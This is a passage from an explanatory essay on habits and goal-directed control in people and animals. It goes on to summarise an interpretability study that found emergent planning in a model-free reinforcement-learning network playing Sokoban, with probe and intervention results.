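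Failing the devaluation test is weaker evidence than passing it. A person who stops working for something she no longer wants must have some record of what the work produces, whereas one who carries on may have a habit, be bad at planning, or still want the thing. De Wit and colleagues make a related point about patients with compulsive disorders, whose failures in these tests may reflect poor goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

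Recent experiments suggest that long practice creates habits in people, but that people can usually override them. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. Those with the most practice were more biased towards the familiar responses when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. A person can therefore have a habit and a plan at once, and which one controls her response can depend on how long she waits.

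Researchers have not yet agreed on a reliable test. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) found divergent results when it compared a devaluation task with one in which people had to learn new responses to old signals. Participants had only two responses to choose from, so it was hard to tell a habitual slip from a random error. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues changed what a response led to instead of what its outcome was worth, but this did not reveal habits either. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022), repetition made people feel that their responses were more automatic but did not make them less sensitive to the outcome. The paper suggests that measurable habits may take weeks or months to form, rather than a few days.

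### Plans inside a network trained by reward

These experiments treat planning and learning from reward as two processes that an animal may have side by side. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a program that has more than habits even though it has only model-free learning, which one would not expect.

The program is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and planning ahead helps. The network learned from rewards over 250 million steps of play, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for searching through possible moves. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks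 of this design solve more puzzles if they have to wait before their first move. This suggests that they plan, but a complicated set of habits might produce the same result.

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. To count as planning, the network must form such sequences, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. To look for plans, they asked whether the player will step onto each square of the board again, and if so from which direction, and whether a box will leave that square again, and in which direction. The network holds 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. For each question, they trained a probe, a simple formula that multiplies the 32 numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, to predict the answer. They used 3,000 games to set the weights and another 1,000 to test them.

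The probe did far better than a similar formula that was given only the board. The probe is too simple to compute a route, so the information must already have been in the network. This is not yet evidence of a plan. Someone who knew the strengths of x, y and z in Hull's organism could predict its whole first cycle, although nothing in the organism represents that series in advance.

Other evidence weakens the comparison with Hull's organism. When the researchers drew the probe's predictions for the whole board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one, or sent a box to a different target. When the researchers gave the network 15 more rounds of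 computation by making it wait for five moves, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately. In Hull's organism, waiting only lets failed responses recover.

The researchers then changed the plans directly. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. The weights that the probe used to detect an answer also gave them a way to insert that answer. If w is the list of weights for "a box will leave this square to the right" and g is the network's list of numbers for the square, the probe's score for that answer is w · g, the sum of the products. Adding w to g changes the score to:

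w · (g + w) = w · g + w · w

Since w · w is always positive, the score goes up. The researchers used this method to mark the squares on the short route as ones the player or the box would never use, and to mark the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. For comparison, they made changes of similar size with random weights. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

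| Layer | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is the best evidence in the study, because it shows that the numbers help cause the moves. By contrast, adding a bead to one of MENACE's boxes can change a single move but not a route. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly selected examples in which the network replaced a poor route with a better one. Bush and colleagues also found that the arrows became readable at about the same point in training that the network began to benefit from waiting. That fits their account, but many abilities improve together during training.

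They also report evidence of planning in a network with a different design, and in a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Players who do not think ahead do badly at Sokoban, and the main network's grid of numbers matches the grid of the puzzle, which must make plans easier for the network to form and for researchers to find.

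The network is called "model-free" because of how it learned and because its designers did not build a model into it. Learning from reward may still create something inside the network that works like a model, because reward can strengthen whatever produces good moves, and planning does so in this puzzle.

The network would still probably fail Adams's test. Its connections are fixed after training, and it receives no input about what a box on a target is worth. If putting a box on a target were penalised instead of rewarded, the network would presumably plan its route to the target as carefully as before. A rat that has been rewarded for 100 lever presses can stop working for food it has come to dislike, but pressing a lever requires hardly any planning. An agent can therefore plan how to reach a goal without being able to reconsider whether the goal is worth reaching.
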